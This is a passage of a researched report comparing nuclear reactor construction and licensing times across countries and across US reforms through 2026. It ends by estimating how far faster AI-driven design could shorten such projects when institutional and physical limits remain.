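| 2001–05 | 47 (4) | 54 (4) | 59 (6) |
| 2006–10 | 53 (1) | 51 (1) | 68 (4) |
| 2011–15 | none | 56 (3) | 67 (18) |
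| 2016–19 | none | 103 (2) | 68 (17) |

For decades, Japan built reactors faster than the other three countries. Its median construction time was 49 months for reactors connected in 1986–90, 46 for 1991–95 and 42 for 1996–2000. The higher average of 61 months for 1995–2000 in the earlier table is mostly due to Monju, an experimental fast reactor that took about nine years. Two of the three reactors behind the 42-month median were the first of a new General Electric design of more than 1,300 megawatts, so a large reactor of a new design does not have to take long to build. The Japanese firms that built them had helped to design them and had been building similar reactors without a break.

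Japan's utilities were private companies, like most American ones, but they planned their plants within a framework set by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. Japan also had institutional delays, mostly before utilities poured concrete, when little money was at stake and no crews were idle. The OTA put site approval at two to three years, mainly because of negotiations with local governments, and the ministry budgeted about $60 million for public works in places that accepted a plant. The faster Japanese plants took five or six years from reactor order to commercial operation, and the slower ones took nine or ten.

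In South Korea the state-owned utility chose one design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Median building times stayed between 51 and 62 months for 30 years, until the utility moved to a larger design, the APR-1400. The first two APR-1400s connected to the grid had a median of 103 months. Pielke gives 72 to 79 months for the first four, but that cannot be right for two of them, Shin-Hanul 1 and 2. Crews poured their first concrete in July 2012 and June 2013, and neither had reached the grid by the end of 2020, 101 and 90 months later. Shin-Hanul 2 eventually took 126 months, according to Statista's *median construction time for reactors since 1981*. Pielke's figures probably come from schedules made before the plants were finished. A Korean company took 97 months to build the first APR-1400 at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates.

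China has the most recent experience. It connected 45 reactors to the grid between 2001 and 2019, and the median construction time for each five-year group was between 59 and 68 months. Zhangzhou 1 and 2, which use a Chinese design called Hualong One, took 61 and 62 months. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) attributes Zhangzhou 2's short construction time to building standard designs in series. Dates in two editions of the IAEA's yearbook imply that Tianwan 5 took 56 months but Fangchenggang 4, another Hualong One, took 88.

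Unfamiliar designs slowed China as well. Its first four AP1000s (the Westinghouse design also used at Vogtle in Georgia) and its first two EPRs each took roughly eight and a half to nine years to build. These projects had state-owned builders, steady orders and no lawsuits delaying them, but engineers were still finishing parts of the designs and suppliers were making some components for the first time.

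### How fast experienced builders can go

These figures give a rough minimum time for building a large reactor with practiced crews and a finished design. The fastest Japanese group reached the grid in a median of three and a half years. Sustainability by Numbers' *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* used IAEA data on reactors finished by March 2023 and found that none started since 1990 went from first concrete to commercial operation in less than four years. The two figures agree if final testing after grid connection takes about six months.

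The Energy Information Administration's averages for American plants count from site preparation, which starts before the first concrete is poured. If that earlier work takes about a year, the minimum construction time is about 60 months. The typical South Korean or Chinese reactor, which took 51 to 68 months from first concrete to grid connection, would take about 70 to 85. American plants begun between 1970 and 1975 took about 132 months, four to six years longer than experienced builders needed.

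Those years were not all spent waiting for permission. The floor on construction time reflects how many crews fit in a building, how fast factories make heavy parts and how long inspections take, so it is not a physical limit. But it suggests that American schedules were far too short from the start. Owners who broke ground in 1970 and 1971 planned to finish in 59 months, as fast as the world's fastest builders managed 25 years later, though many of these owners had never built a reactor.

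Builders have completed much simpler reactors far faster. The U.S. Army and its contractor Du Pont built the B reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Work on the reactor began in the second half of 1943, and it started up in September 1944, about a year later. There was no license to apply for, since Congress had not yet created a nuclear regulator. Set against the 42 months of the fastest Japanese group, this looks like evidence that licensing and modern rules account for most of the time. But the two were very different machines:

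- Hanford B produced heat and plutonium but no electricity, so it had no turbines, generators or steam system.
- It was designed for 250 megawatts of heat, about a twelfth of the output of a 1,000-megawatt power plant.
- Water from the Columbia River flowed once through its tubes at low pressure and returned to the river. It needed no thick steel pressure vessel and had no containment.
- The government moved residents off the land and relied on distance to protect everyone else. As many as 45,000 people worked at the Hanford site, with wartime priority for materials.

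The project also took a technical risk that a utility could not have taken with a billion-dollar plant. Within about a day of starting, the reactor shut itself down because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going, which physicists had not expected. As a precaution, Du Pont's engineers had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' design called for, and operators overcame the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. The reactor reached full power in February 1945, so it took closer to a year and a half to work as intended.

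Vallecitos, a small licensed power reactor in California, falls between these cases. It took 21 months to build in 1956 and 1957, but its output was only a few percent of a later plant's. Exempting a 1970s plant from licensing would have saved the permit review, but crews would still have had to build the containment and the steam plant. Regulators required some of that work, so even the minimum construction time includes time added by safety rules.

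### Standard designs, unfinished reactors and hidden faults

The comparison is difficult mainly because the faster countries differed from the United States in several ways at once. They had steadier orders, fewer buyers and more standard designs, as well as different licensing. Pielke cites a 2015 study in which Berthélemy and Escobar-Rangel argued that builders learn by repeating the same design with the same firm, not from the industry's total experience. If so, France might still have built quickly, and the United States slowly, even if France had held American-style hearings and the United States had not.

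West Germany helps separate these causes. The OTA considered its licensing as complex as the American system, with seven state authorities, each relying on its own inspection agency. Citizens could sue, and lawsuits stopped four plants in the mid-1970s. During that decade, engineering work per plant tripled and quality paperwork quintupled. The IAEA's average construction time for German reactors, including a few in East Germany, rose from 57 months for those connected to the grid in 1971–76 to 107 months for those connected in 1983–88, close to the American pattern.

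In 1982 the manufacturer Kraftwerk Union began to license a "convoy" of reactors with one design. Without any change in the law, it persuaded the authorities to simplify their paperwork and to give each inspection agency one part of the design to review for all the plants. Germany built three of these reactors, in roughly 64 to 74 months each. Three plants from an experienced manufacturer are a small sample, but they suggest that a standard design can recover much of the lost time even where opponents can still go to court. Standardization was partly a decision about regulation, because the plan depended on regulators agreeing to review the design once and not reopen it.

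Countries eventually change even their standard designs, however. Pielke describes a disagreement over nuclear costs. Arnulf Grubler thinks they rise because each generation of reactors is more complex, while Lovering and colleagues answer that Japan and South Korea avoided this by gradually improving stable designs. The building times of France's later reactors and South Korea's APR-1400s fit Grubler's account, while those of Japan's large 1990s reactors fit Lovering's.

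The medians also leave out unfinished reactors. Japan started building Shimane 3 in October 2006 and Ohma in May 2010, but the Fukushima accident stopped most of its nuclear program in 2011, and neither reactor had reached the grid by the end of 2020. Including them would make Japan's recent record look much worse. The IAEA collects dates but not owners' original schedules, so its data cannot be used to calculate slippage for comparison with the American figures. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), the countries and operators who submit the data are solely responsible for its accuracy.

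A fast schedule can also mean that inspectors missed something. In 2012 South Korean authorities learned that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, and investigators later found faked test results for cables. Replacing cables at two of the new APR-1400s caused part of their delay. Some of the earlier plants, built in under five years, also had parts with forged papers. In Japan, a commission appointed by parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima plant was unprepared for a large tsunami because its owner and the regulators had colluded. Nothing similar is known about the French series. The OTA's figures up to 1983 show French reactors producing about 56 percent of their maximum output and American reactors of the same type about 55 percent, but output is a poor measure of whether a plant could survive a rare accident.

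## 1978 to 2026: attempts to shorten licensing and construction

In March 1978, while France was building its standard series, the Carter administration sent Congress the Nuclear Siting and Licensing Act. The bill was meant to give American utilities some of the same advantages and to cut the time from planning to operation from about ten years to six. The administration was divided over it and wrote 20 drafts, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Facilitating the Nuclear Alternative*. The bill mostly followed the position of Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, a former AEC chairman, who wanted to remove delays that he blamed on procedure and intervenors. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, had wanted to suspend all licensing until someone had a credible plan for nuclear waste.

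Ehrlich wrote his CBO paper to help Congress judge this bill, and he expected much less from it than its backers did. By his count, a licensing law could affect only about a third of all delay, or 12 to 18 months per reactor, nearly all of it before the construction permit was issued.

| Provision of the bill | Ehrlich's estimate of permit review time saved |
|---|---|
| Standard designs, approved for five years | 12 to 18 months, if the NRC left the designs alone and shortened its other reviews to match |
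| Early approval of sites, valid for ten years | Up to a year, but only in combination with standard designs |
| No compulsory review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | 2 to 3 months |
| Narrower hearings, with some funding for intervenors | A few months at most |
| State environmental reviews in place of federal ones | Some time, in states with strict procedures |
| Operating licenses issued early or provisionally | Almost none |

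These savings overlap. Ehrlich thought the whole bill would cut the average permit review from 30 months to 24 by the early 1980s, and by as much as 15 months later in the decade. He expected little change in construction time. Suppliers could have saved about six months of construction by keeping standard parts in stock, but he doubted they would while the NRC might still change the designs.

His evidence for standard designs was good. When four power stations used one design, NRC staff spent 2.5 person-years on each safety review instead of the usual ten. But the agency also had more than 100 unresolved safety questions about reactors, and thought that resolving over 30 of them could make plants significantly safer. Freezing a design would also have preserved its faults. Early site approval carried a different risk. A utility that had already spent money on a site could argue that refusing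 the reactor would waste that money, and Ehrlich thought that regulators had been too receptive to this argument before.

Ehrlich also described a "full push" modeled on European practice. The Department of Energy would license reactors, and the NRC would deal only with radiation. Licensing would take a year, with no public participation. He noted that this made sense only if reactors were a mature technology. The Three Mile Island accident happened within weeks of his paper, and Congress passed neither version.

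### One license instead of two

In April 1989 the NRC adopted much of the 1978 plan through its own rules, Part 52. A company could apply for an early site permit, which settles most questions about a location for up to 20 years. A reactor vendor could ask the NRC to certify a standard design, which utilities could then use without defending it again at each site. A utility could use both in an application for a combined license, a single license to build and operate.

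The main public hearing on a combined license comes before construction, when a refusal costs the owner least. The license lists the inspections, tests and analyses that will show whether the finished plant matches it, and the acceptance criteria for each. Once the NRC finds that the plant has met all the criteria, the owner can load fuel. Opponents of a plant can get a second hearing only by showing that it has not met, or will not meet, one of them. Opponents of the rule sued, and a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of it in 1990. The full court upheld the rule in 1992, and Congress wrote the combined license into law that October in the Energy Policy Act.

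The new process addressed the problem at Shoreham and Seabrook, where owners had finished their reactors before learning whether they could run them. It did not directly speed up construction, and it depended on utilities choosing designs that engineers had actually completed.

The NRC eventually issued combined licenses for 14 reactors at eight sites. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) repeats a claim that the agency has approved only two plants since 1989, but two is the number that owners started to build. The other owners did not build because natural gas had become cheap and electricity demand was flat.

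### Vogtle and Summer

A group led by Georgia Power added two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors to its Vogtle plant, and South Carolina Electric & Gas and its partner Santee Cooper began building two at V.C. Summer. The NRC had first certified the AP1000 design in 2006.

| | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 | Summer 2 | Summer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License application | March 2008 | March 2008 | March 2008 | March 2008 |
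| Combined license | February 2012 | February 2012 | March 2012 | March 2012 |
| License review (months) | 46 | 46 | 48 | 48 |
| First concrete | March 2013 | November 2013 | March 2013 | November 2013 |
| Original target for commercial operation | April 2016 | April 2017 | April 2016 | January 2019 |
| Outcome | Operating, July 2023 | Operating, April 2024 | Abandoned, July 2017 | Abandoned, July 2017 |
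| License to target (months) | 50 | 62 | 48 | 81 |
| License to outcome (months) | 138 | 147 | 64 | 64 |

The license reviews took longer than the average for any year in Ehrlich's table, including 1977, when the average was 39 months. The main reason was that Westinghouse asked in 2007 to amend the certified design, and the NRC did not approve the changes until December 2011. The NRC was therefore reviewing the design and the utilities' applications at the same time, although under Part 52 the design review was supposed to come first.

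Vogtle 3 and 4 ran 88 and 85 months behind schedule, compared with an average of 73 months for plants of 1970–71. The owners set their target dates about three years before they had a license, so some optimism was understandable, but waiting for regulatory approval caused only a small part of the delay.

Vogtle's first problem was in its foundations, where NRC inspectors found in 2012 that some of the steel reinforcement did not match the licensed design. The builders had to apply for a license amendment, and they could not pour the first concrete until March 2013. A combined license fixes the design in such detail that a change an engineer would once have settled on site may need the NRC's approval. Settling the design in advance was especially burdensome because the detailed engineering was still unfinished.

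The AP1000's designers planned to save time by having a factory build large steel modules that crews would join on site. The factory, in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had little experience with nuclear work. It shipped parts late, often with faulty welds or missing records, and workers at both sites had to repair them. Crews did not lift the first very large module into place at Vogtle until March 2014.

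Westinghouse and its construction partner also quarreled over who should pay for the delays. Westinghouse bought the partner's nuclear construction business at the end of 2015 and took on most of the risk of overruns, then filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Southern Nuclear, Georgia Power's sister company, took charge at Vogtle and hired Bechtel to manage construction. The owners of the Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it that July, after spending about $9 billion. Bechtel had reviewed the project for them in 2015 and warned that the engineering was incomplete and the schedule unrealistic.

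Delays continued after Bechtel arrived. Productivity stayed below plan, and in April 2020 Georgia Power cut the workforce at Vogtle by about a fifth because of the coronavirus pandemic. In 2021 NRC inspectors found that crews at Unit 3 had run some safety cables too close together, the hazard that had led to new rules after the Browns Ferry fire. Workers had to reroute the cables. Vibrating pipes then delayed the start of Unit 3 in early 2023, and a failed coolant pump delayed Unit 4 that autumn.

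The combined license worked as intended at the end of the project. Southern Nuclear reported at the end of July 2022 that Unit 3 had met all its criteria, and the NRC cleared it to load fuel within days, without a second hearing. Part 52 had removed the risk that a finished plant would wait a long time for regulatory approval, but each unit still took about ten years from first concrete to grid connection. Unit 4, at 123 months, was no quicker than Unit 3, at 121. China's first AP1000s took nearly as long, which suggests that the design and its suppliers contributed more to the long construction times than American licensing did.

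### New laws and deadlines

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write new rules for advanced reactors. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 lowered licensing fees, offered prizes for new technology, and required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that safety reviews would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

President Trump went further in May 2025 with four executive orders. One of them, Executive Order 14300, limits the NRC to 18 months for a decision on a new reactor and 12 months for one on extending an old reactor's license. It also told the agency to propose new regulations within nine months and finish them within 18, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The NRC published its largest proposal on July 1, 2026, more than four months late. The 553-page document would change Part 52, the older two-license rules in Part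 50, and several others. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, after the 18-month deadline.

The NRC has finished several smaller rules:

- **Part 53**, which the commissioners affirmed in March 2026, is an optional route for new kinds of reactor. It relies much more on calculating the probability of accidents than on fixed requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final text dropped a proposed duty to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable".
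- **A general environmental review** took effect in May 2026. It settles 100 of 119 environmental questions in advance for any project that stays within set limits, according to National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026).
- **Contested hearings** announced from December 3, 2026 must normally end within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complex the application is. Hearings will start soon after the NRC admits an objection instead of waiting for the staff to finish its review.

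These rules may save less time than they seem to, because the environmental review, the hearing and the safety review run partly in parallel. At the Kemmerer and Long Mott plants, which received permits in 2026, NRC staff finished the environmental review before the safety review, so a faster environmental review alone would not have brought the permits forward. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, similarly expects that hearings under the new schedule will "never be the long pole in the tent", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026).

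A 2023 NRC rule may matter more to local opponents. It lets the owners of small reactors justify an emergency zone much smaller than ten miles, possibly no larger than the site. With a zone that small, a county could not stop a plant by withholding an evacuation plan, the way Suffolk County stopped Shoreham.

### Permit months in 2026

The NRC approved three commercial plants in 2026. The table counts from the date on which the agency accepted the application for review.

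| Plant | Accepted | Permit | Months | Months in the first schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer 1, Wyoming (345 megawatts) | May 2024 | March 2026 | 22 | 27 |
| Clinch River 1, Tennessee (300 megawatts) | July 2025 | September 2026 | Nearly 15 | 17 |
| Long Mott, Texas (four reactors of 80 megawatts) | May 2025 | November 2026 | 18 | 18 |

Reviews in the early 1970s averaged 24 to 29 months, counted the same way, so the new ones are faster, though by less than some announcements imply. The NRC (2026) said its staff finished the technical review of Kemmerer in under 18 months, but the permit came about three months later. The agency had hoped to decide by the end of 2025 and missed that target by about three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*.

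All of these counts leave out earlier work. The Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project* reports that X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactors, had been discussing them with the NRC since 2018. The Tennessee Valley Authority had held an early site permit for Clinch River since 2019. The executive order also does not explain all of the speedup. In November 2024, before the order, the NRC issued a construction permit for Hermes 2, a test plant in Tennessee, after what it counts as a 10-month review. It had just reviewed a very similar reactor, and the second review took 60 percent fewer resources than the first, which is close to what Ehrlich had found for standard designs in the 1970s.

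The owners of all three plants chose the older licensing route over a combined license. They get a construction permit first and an operating license later, which lets them start building before the design is complete. X-energy still has to finalize the Long Mott design and find suppliers for its main components. Utilities also started building with incomplete designs in the early 1970s, and doing so again brings back the risk of redesign during construction, even if the NRC asks for few changes.

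Construction time is still unknown for all three. TerraPower, the company behind Kemmerer, began non-nuclear work at the site in June 2024, 21 months before its permit. Dow, which would use Long Mott's power and steam, has not decided whether to build it and expects to consider a preliminary decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. TVA has not announced when construction of Clinch River will start but expects commercial operation in December 2033, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*. That is 87 months after the permit, nearly six times as long as the review took. TVA will probably learn from Ontario Power Generation, which is already building the same design in Canada.

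### Test reactors without an NRC license

A second order from May 2025, Executive Order 14301, relied on the Department of Energy's existing power to authorize reactors for research, development and demonstration. Commercial reactors need NRC approval. The order asked the department to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, and aimed for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from companies that agreed to pay all their own costs.

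A developer signs an agreement with the department, then needs approval for a safety design agreement, a preliminary safety analysis and a final safety analysis. The last step is a readiness review. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs that had reached criticality by late November.

| First criticality, 2026 | Reactor | What is known of its speed |
|---|---|---|
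| April–May | ZiaCore, Los Alamos National Laboratory | Four weeks of experiments at an existing test center in Nevada |
| June 4 | Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | The company began machining the core in January |
| June 18 | Ward 250, Valar Atomics | An empty site nine months earlier, according to the company |
| June 30 | Unity, Deployable Energy | The department selected it in April |
| July 4 | Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | Eight months from groundbreaking according to the company, about ten according to Freedom Bunker |
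| August 5 | Groves-1, Oklo | Less than a year from groundbreaking |
| August 24 | One-fifth-scale eVinci, Westinghouse | A test at the same Nevada center |

Three more reactors were close to starting. Idaho National Laboratory expected its MARVEL reactor to start in December, and Radiant and Last Energy were awaiting the results of their readiness reviews.

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that it had exceeded the president's goal with four reactors. Two of them, Mark-0 and Aalo-X, started up at Idaho National Laboratory, so at most two count if "outside the national laboratories" is read strictly. The program still moved quickly. Valar received approval for its preliminary safety analysis in February and for the final one on April 23, and its reactor reached criticality eight weeks later. Review and construction overlapped so much that the program's reported times cannot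 be divided into time spent on permits and time spent on construction.

They also cover much less work than a power plant's. John Wagner, the director of the Idaho laboratory, said the first of these tests produced essentially no measurable energy, according to POWER's *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*. Antares has since dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor, which it plans to run at full power for six months in 2027. Ward 250 has an initial test rating of 100 kilowatts of heat, about one thirty-thousandth of the heat output of a large 1970s plant. Such reactors need little of the piping, cabling and concrete that took so long at Vogtle. Valar was more ambitious than most, because it installed the cooling and control systems before the test and wanted to reach power operation by July 4.

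The NRC has begun to connect this route to its own. Under a rule it finalized on October 22, companies can use data from Energy Department and military test reactors in commercial applications, provided they identify every difference that could affect safety. Guidance published on November 23 explains how to do this.

### AI and the paperwork

Several organizations now use AI to prepare or search licensing documents. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that uses engineering data to draft the safety reports applicants must file, which engineers then check and correct. The owner of Diablo Canyon has installed a system from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search the plant's records and applicable regulations. Vendors promise large time savings, but their estimates of drafting time do not show how long a review takes, and the Idaho announcement gave no measured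 saving.

Drafting also happens mostly before the NRC accepts an application, so faster drafting would shorten a project without changing the permit times above. It could also speed up the review if it led to fewer mistakes and staff questions. When the NRC moved the Clinch River safety evaluation up from November to June 2026, it credited "review efficiencies" and frequent contact with TVA, so it is unclear what part software played. Even an instant review would have saved TVA about 15 of the 101 months it expects between the NRC's acceptance of the application and commercial operation.

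### Safety and independence

Critics of the recent changes doubt that the NRC can move this fast and still review applications thoroughly. Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would be replacing them with interns and fellows. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Opponents of the October rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York, argued that test data from the military or the Energy Department might be classified, and that both accept different risks and containment standards than apply to civilian plants, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

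The NRC replied that the rule changes no safety requirement and does not transfer any NRC decisions to another agency, and it added a passage saying so explicitly. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the NRC also dropped two proposals from the hearings rule, both of which would have made opposition harder. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have made opponents argue the merits of an objection before the board had admitted it.

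The reply answers the legal objection better than the practical one. An agency can keep its duty to review every application independently and still lack the people to do it well. The 2026 permits don't settle the practical question, because a fault missed in a construction permit review may not appear until construction or operation. The NRC's independence is also weaker than it was. In June 2025 the president dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause, and the deadlines NRC staff must now meet came from the White House.

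The Energy Department both promotes its test reactors and judges their safety, a dual role that also raised concerns when the AEC held it. Ehrlich's "full push" would have given the department a similar role on the grounds that reactor technology was mature, but the department chose these designs because they are new. For tiny reactors that produce almost no power, the danger is small and learning quickly is valuable, but that argument is harder to make for larger tests. In late October the department approved a safety analysis for Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos, the first to cover operation at full power.

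## Would delays of this kind hold back development led by AI?

Faster paperwork would save little of the time that the Clinch River reactor still needs, and any large project engineered by AI systems would face the same problem. If AI made design and analysis very fast but changed nothing else, would a project like a 1970s reactor still take years?

Such delays would almost certainly hold back AI-led development. A rough calculation from the American record gives a little over eight years from site preparation to commercial operation, compared with eleven for plants begun in the early 1970s. Cutting this to about six years would also require institutions to cause no delays, and going below five would require faster construction. Writers on AI disagree about whether institutions would stay as slow as they were.

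### Four kinds of time

The time that reactor projects lost falls roughly into four kinds. Thinking time is spent on design, calculation and paperwork. Experiment time is spent learning things that can be learned only from a test or a running plant. Production time is spent making and installing things, and institutional time is spent waiting for permission, litigation, finance or agreement.

| Kind of time | Examples from the reactor record | What much faster thinking could do |
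|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The two-thirds of a design left until after the construction permit; new calculations for pipe supports; answers to several hundred NRC questions | Remove most of it |
| Experiment | A year of environmental data for each site; cooling tests at the LOFT reactor; about six months of testing after fuel loading | Pick better tests, but hurry few of them |
| Production | Concrete, pipes and cables; late reactor vessels; replacement of installed supports | Little directly, though better designs would leave less work to redo |
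| Institutional | Hearings and appeals; the fight over Shoreham's evacuation plan; the shortage of capital in 1974 | Little, unless the institutions changed too |

Some delays belong to more than one kind. An NRC engineer reviewing an application is doing thinking work, but if the application goes unread because the agency has too few engineers, the delay is institutional. Postponements due to lower demand forecasts, which the CBO identified as the largest single cause of delay, are harder to classify. The owners needed nobody's permission and no longer wanted the plant by the original date, but the effect on the site was much like that of waiting for a loan. AI-led development would probably not repeat this delay, because data centers now need more electricity than grids can easily supply.

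Regulatory time is the hardest to classify because some of it was spent learning from experience, as with the new requirements that followed Browns Ferry, Millstone 1 and Three Mile Island. Faster thinking could have replaced some of that experience. A careful reader of the drawings could have seen that the cables at Browns Ferry ran too close together. Intervenors in the Black Fox case had warned of the kind of failure that later contributed to Three Mile Island, but better analysis would have helped only if the licensing board had believed it. Other faults appeared only in the physical equipment, such as the broken crankshaft at Shoreham and the vibrating pipes at Vogtle 3.

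A single plant also builds up operating experience slowly. Ten reactors running for a year give as many reactor-years of experience as one reactor running for ten, so regulators learn faster from a large fleet. But utilities in the 1970s did not wait for those lessons before building more plants, so many of the lessons led to rework at unfinished plants.

### A worked example

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how much a project gains when only part of it speeds up:

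T' = T(1 − f + f/s)

T is the original time, f is the share of that time that speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and T' is the new total. As s grows, T' approaches T(1 − f), the time taken by everything that did not speed up.

For plants begun between 1970 and 1975, T is about 132 months, measured from site preparation to commercial operation. The fastest foreign builders' times suggest a minimum of about 60 months, measured the same way. The table below divides the other 72 months into four parts, and the size of each part is an assumption.

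| Part of the 132 months | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the pace of the fastest foreign builders | 60 | Estimated from reactors built in Japan |
| Waiting for drawings and calculations | 16 | Assumed |
| Taking out and redoing finished work | 16 | Assumed |
| Late equipment and slow work | 16 | Assumed |
| Waiting for money, demand, permission or courts | 24 | Assumed, with the CBO's count as a guide |

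The 24 months of waiting are the 17 months the CBO attributed to demand, financing and the public sector, plus about seven for the licensing pause after Three Mile Island. Nobody has measured how the remaining 48 months divide, so the example splits them evenly.

If AI made design ten times faster and affected nothing else, f would be 16/132, or 0.121. The new total would be 132 × (1 − 0.121 + 0.012), or about 118 months. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. For rework, "ten times faster" means a finished, well-checked design prevents nine-tenths of it.

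| What speeds up | Share of the time (f) | Total if ten times faster (months) | Total if it vanished (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | 0.12 | 118 | 116 |
| Design and rework | 0.24 | 103 | 100 |
| Waiting for money, demand, permission or courts | 0.18 | 110 | 108 |
| Design, rework and waiting | 0.42 | 82 | 76 |
| Everything above the floor | 0.55 | 67 | 60 |

Making design instant rather than ten times faster saves only two more months. A complete design saves more time by preventing rework. Removing design time, rework and waiting leaves 76 months, about what South Korean and Chinese builders typically needed and close to the 75 that St. Lucie 2 took from its construction permit. Those builders did it without AI, so 76 months is at least realistic.

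The split between rework and waiting is the weakest part of the example. The Electric Power Research Institute's study found that deliberate delay added only about ten months at the plants it affected. If waiting accounted for only ten of the 24 months and rework for the other 14, perfect design would cut the total to 86 months, while perfect institutions would cut it only to 122. Faster thinking would then save far more time than easier permission.

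The formula also treats the parts as consecutive steps, but in practice they overlap. At Catawba, a shortage of money and a review of the emergency cooling design were delaying the same reactors at the same time, so removing only one would have saved no time. The savings could also exceed those in the table, because a shorter build leaves less time for new rules to be introduced.

Building the plant in two years would mean doing the 60 months of floor work two and a half times as fast, with no time lost to anything else. That takes robots, factory-made sections or a much smaller reactor. AI might help design all three, but at Vogtle the factory-made sections arrived late and needed repairs.

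The 132 months also leave out planning and the early part of the permit review. An AI system could write the safety report in days, but the utility would still need a year of measurements at the site unless the regulator accepted less.

### Would institutions stay slow?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five limits on what AI could speed up even if it were smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints and the laws of physics. Experiments often have to follow one another, he writes, so a large project may have a minimum duration that no intelligence can shorten. He also notes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. The AEC was in a similar position during its hearing on emergency cooling.

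Amodei's examples of human constraints include nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators, which he says work but have had their impact greatly reduced by "regulations or misplaced fears." The construction record supports only part of this, since regulation was one of several causes of reactor delays and some of the fears were reasonable.

Amodei expects human constraints to be tight at first and to loosen as AI finds lawful ways around them, such as better clinical trials or new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, agrees with much of his essay but expects slower progress because it considers legal and institutional limits tighter than he does. A reader who answered Amodei on the forum LessWrong took the opposite view, arguing that nobody could be confident that no way around a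 bottleneck existed once AI had put more intellectual labor into it than civilization has ever spent on any topic.

Shoreham is a useful test of that argument. More analysis would not have given Long Island more evacuation roads, but a clever designer might have avoided the dispute with a reactor that needed a much smaller emergency zone, which the NRC now allows in some cases. The designer would have needed the idea before the company spent its money on a large reactor.

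The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the limits to last for decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes improvements in AI methods from the products that use them and from the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but people have to reorganize their work around the products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because owners first had to redesign the layout of the whole plant.

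They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis in hospital patients. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they again list regulation among the limits, along with the need to build products and change how organizations work.

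Narayanan and Kapoor do not use nuclear power as evidence for these limits. They mention reactors as machines that must be controlled faster than people can manage. Engineers use narrow automatic systems for this, while people run the plant as a whole. But the history of reactor construction would have fit their argument. In the ordering boom of the 1960s, utilities adopted large reactors before anyone had learned to build them, and much of the learning then happened through delays on half-built plants.

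*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that strict limits hold back AI progress. It summarizes Narayanan and Kapoor as thinking that people will be too worried about safety to use AI widely for a very long time. The reactor record suggests that this version of the argument is too narrow. Worry about safety explains only some of the lost time, and an eager owner could still run out of cash or hire a contractor who had never built a reactor.

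In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, forecast that AI could make the economy grow far faster than it ever has. They consider regulation as an objection, and expect AI rules to be "more like nuclear arms control and less like the regulation of nuclear energy". Arms control has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it.

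Epoch's researchers conclude that regulation may delay the economic effects of AI but is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, for two main reasons. First, AI could bring such wealth and military advantage that governments would hesitate to hold it back. Second, better algorithms and cheaper chips would make any given system easier to train, so enforcement would need more and more surveillance. They also cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans from the 1780s on, and Parliament repealed them in the 1840s. The researchers admit that there are few good historical precedents.

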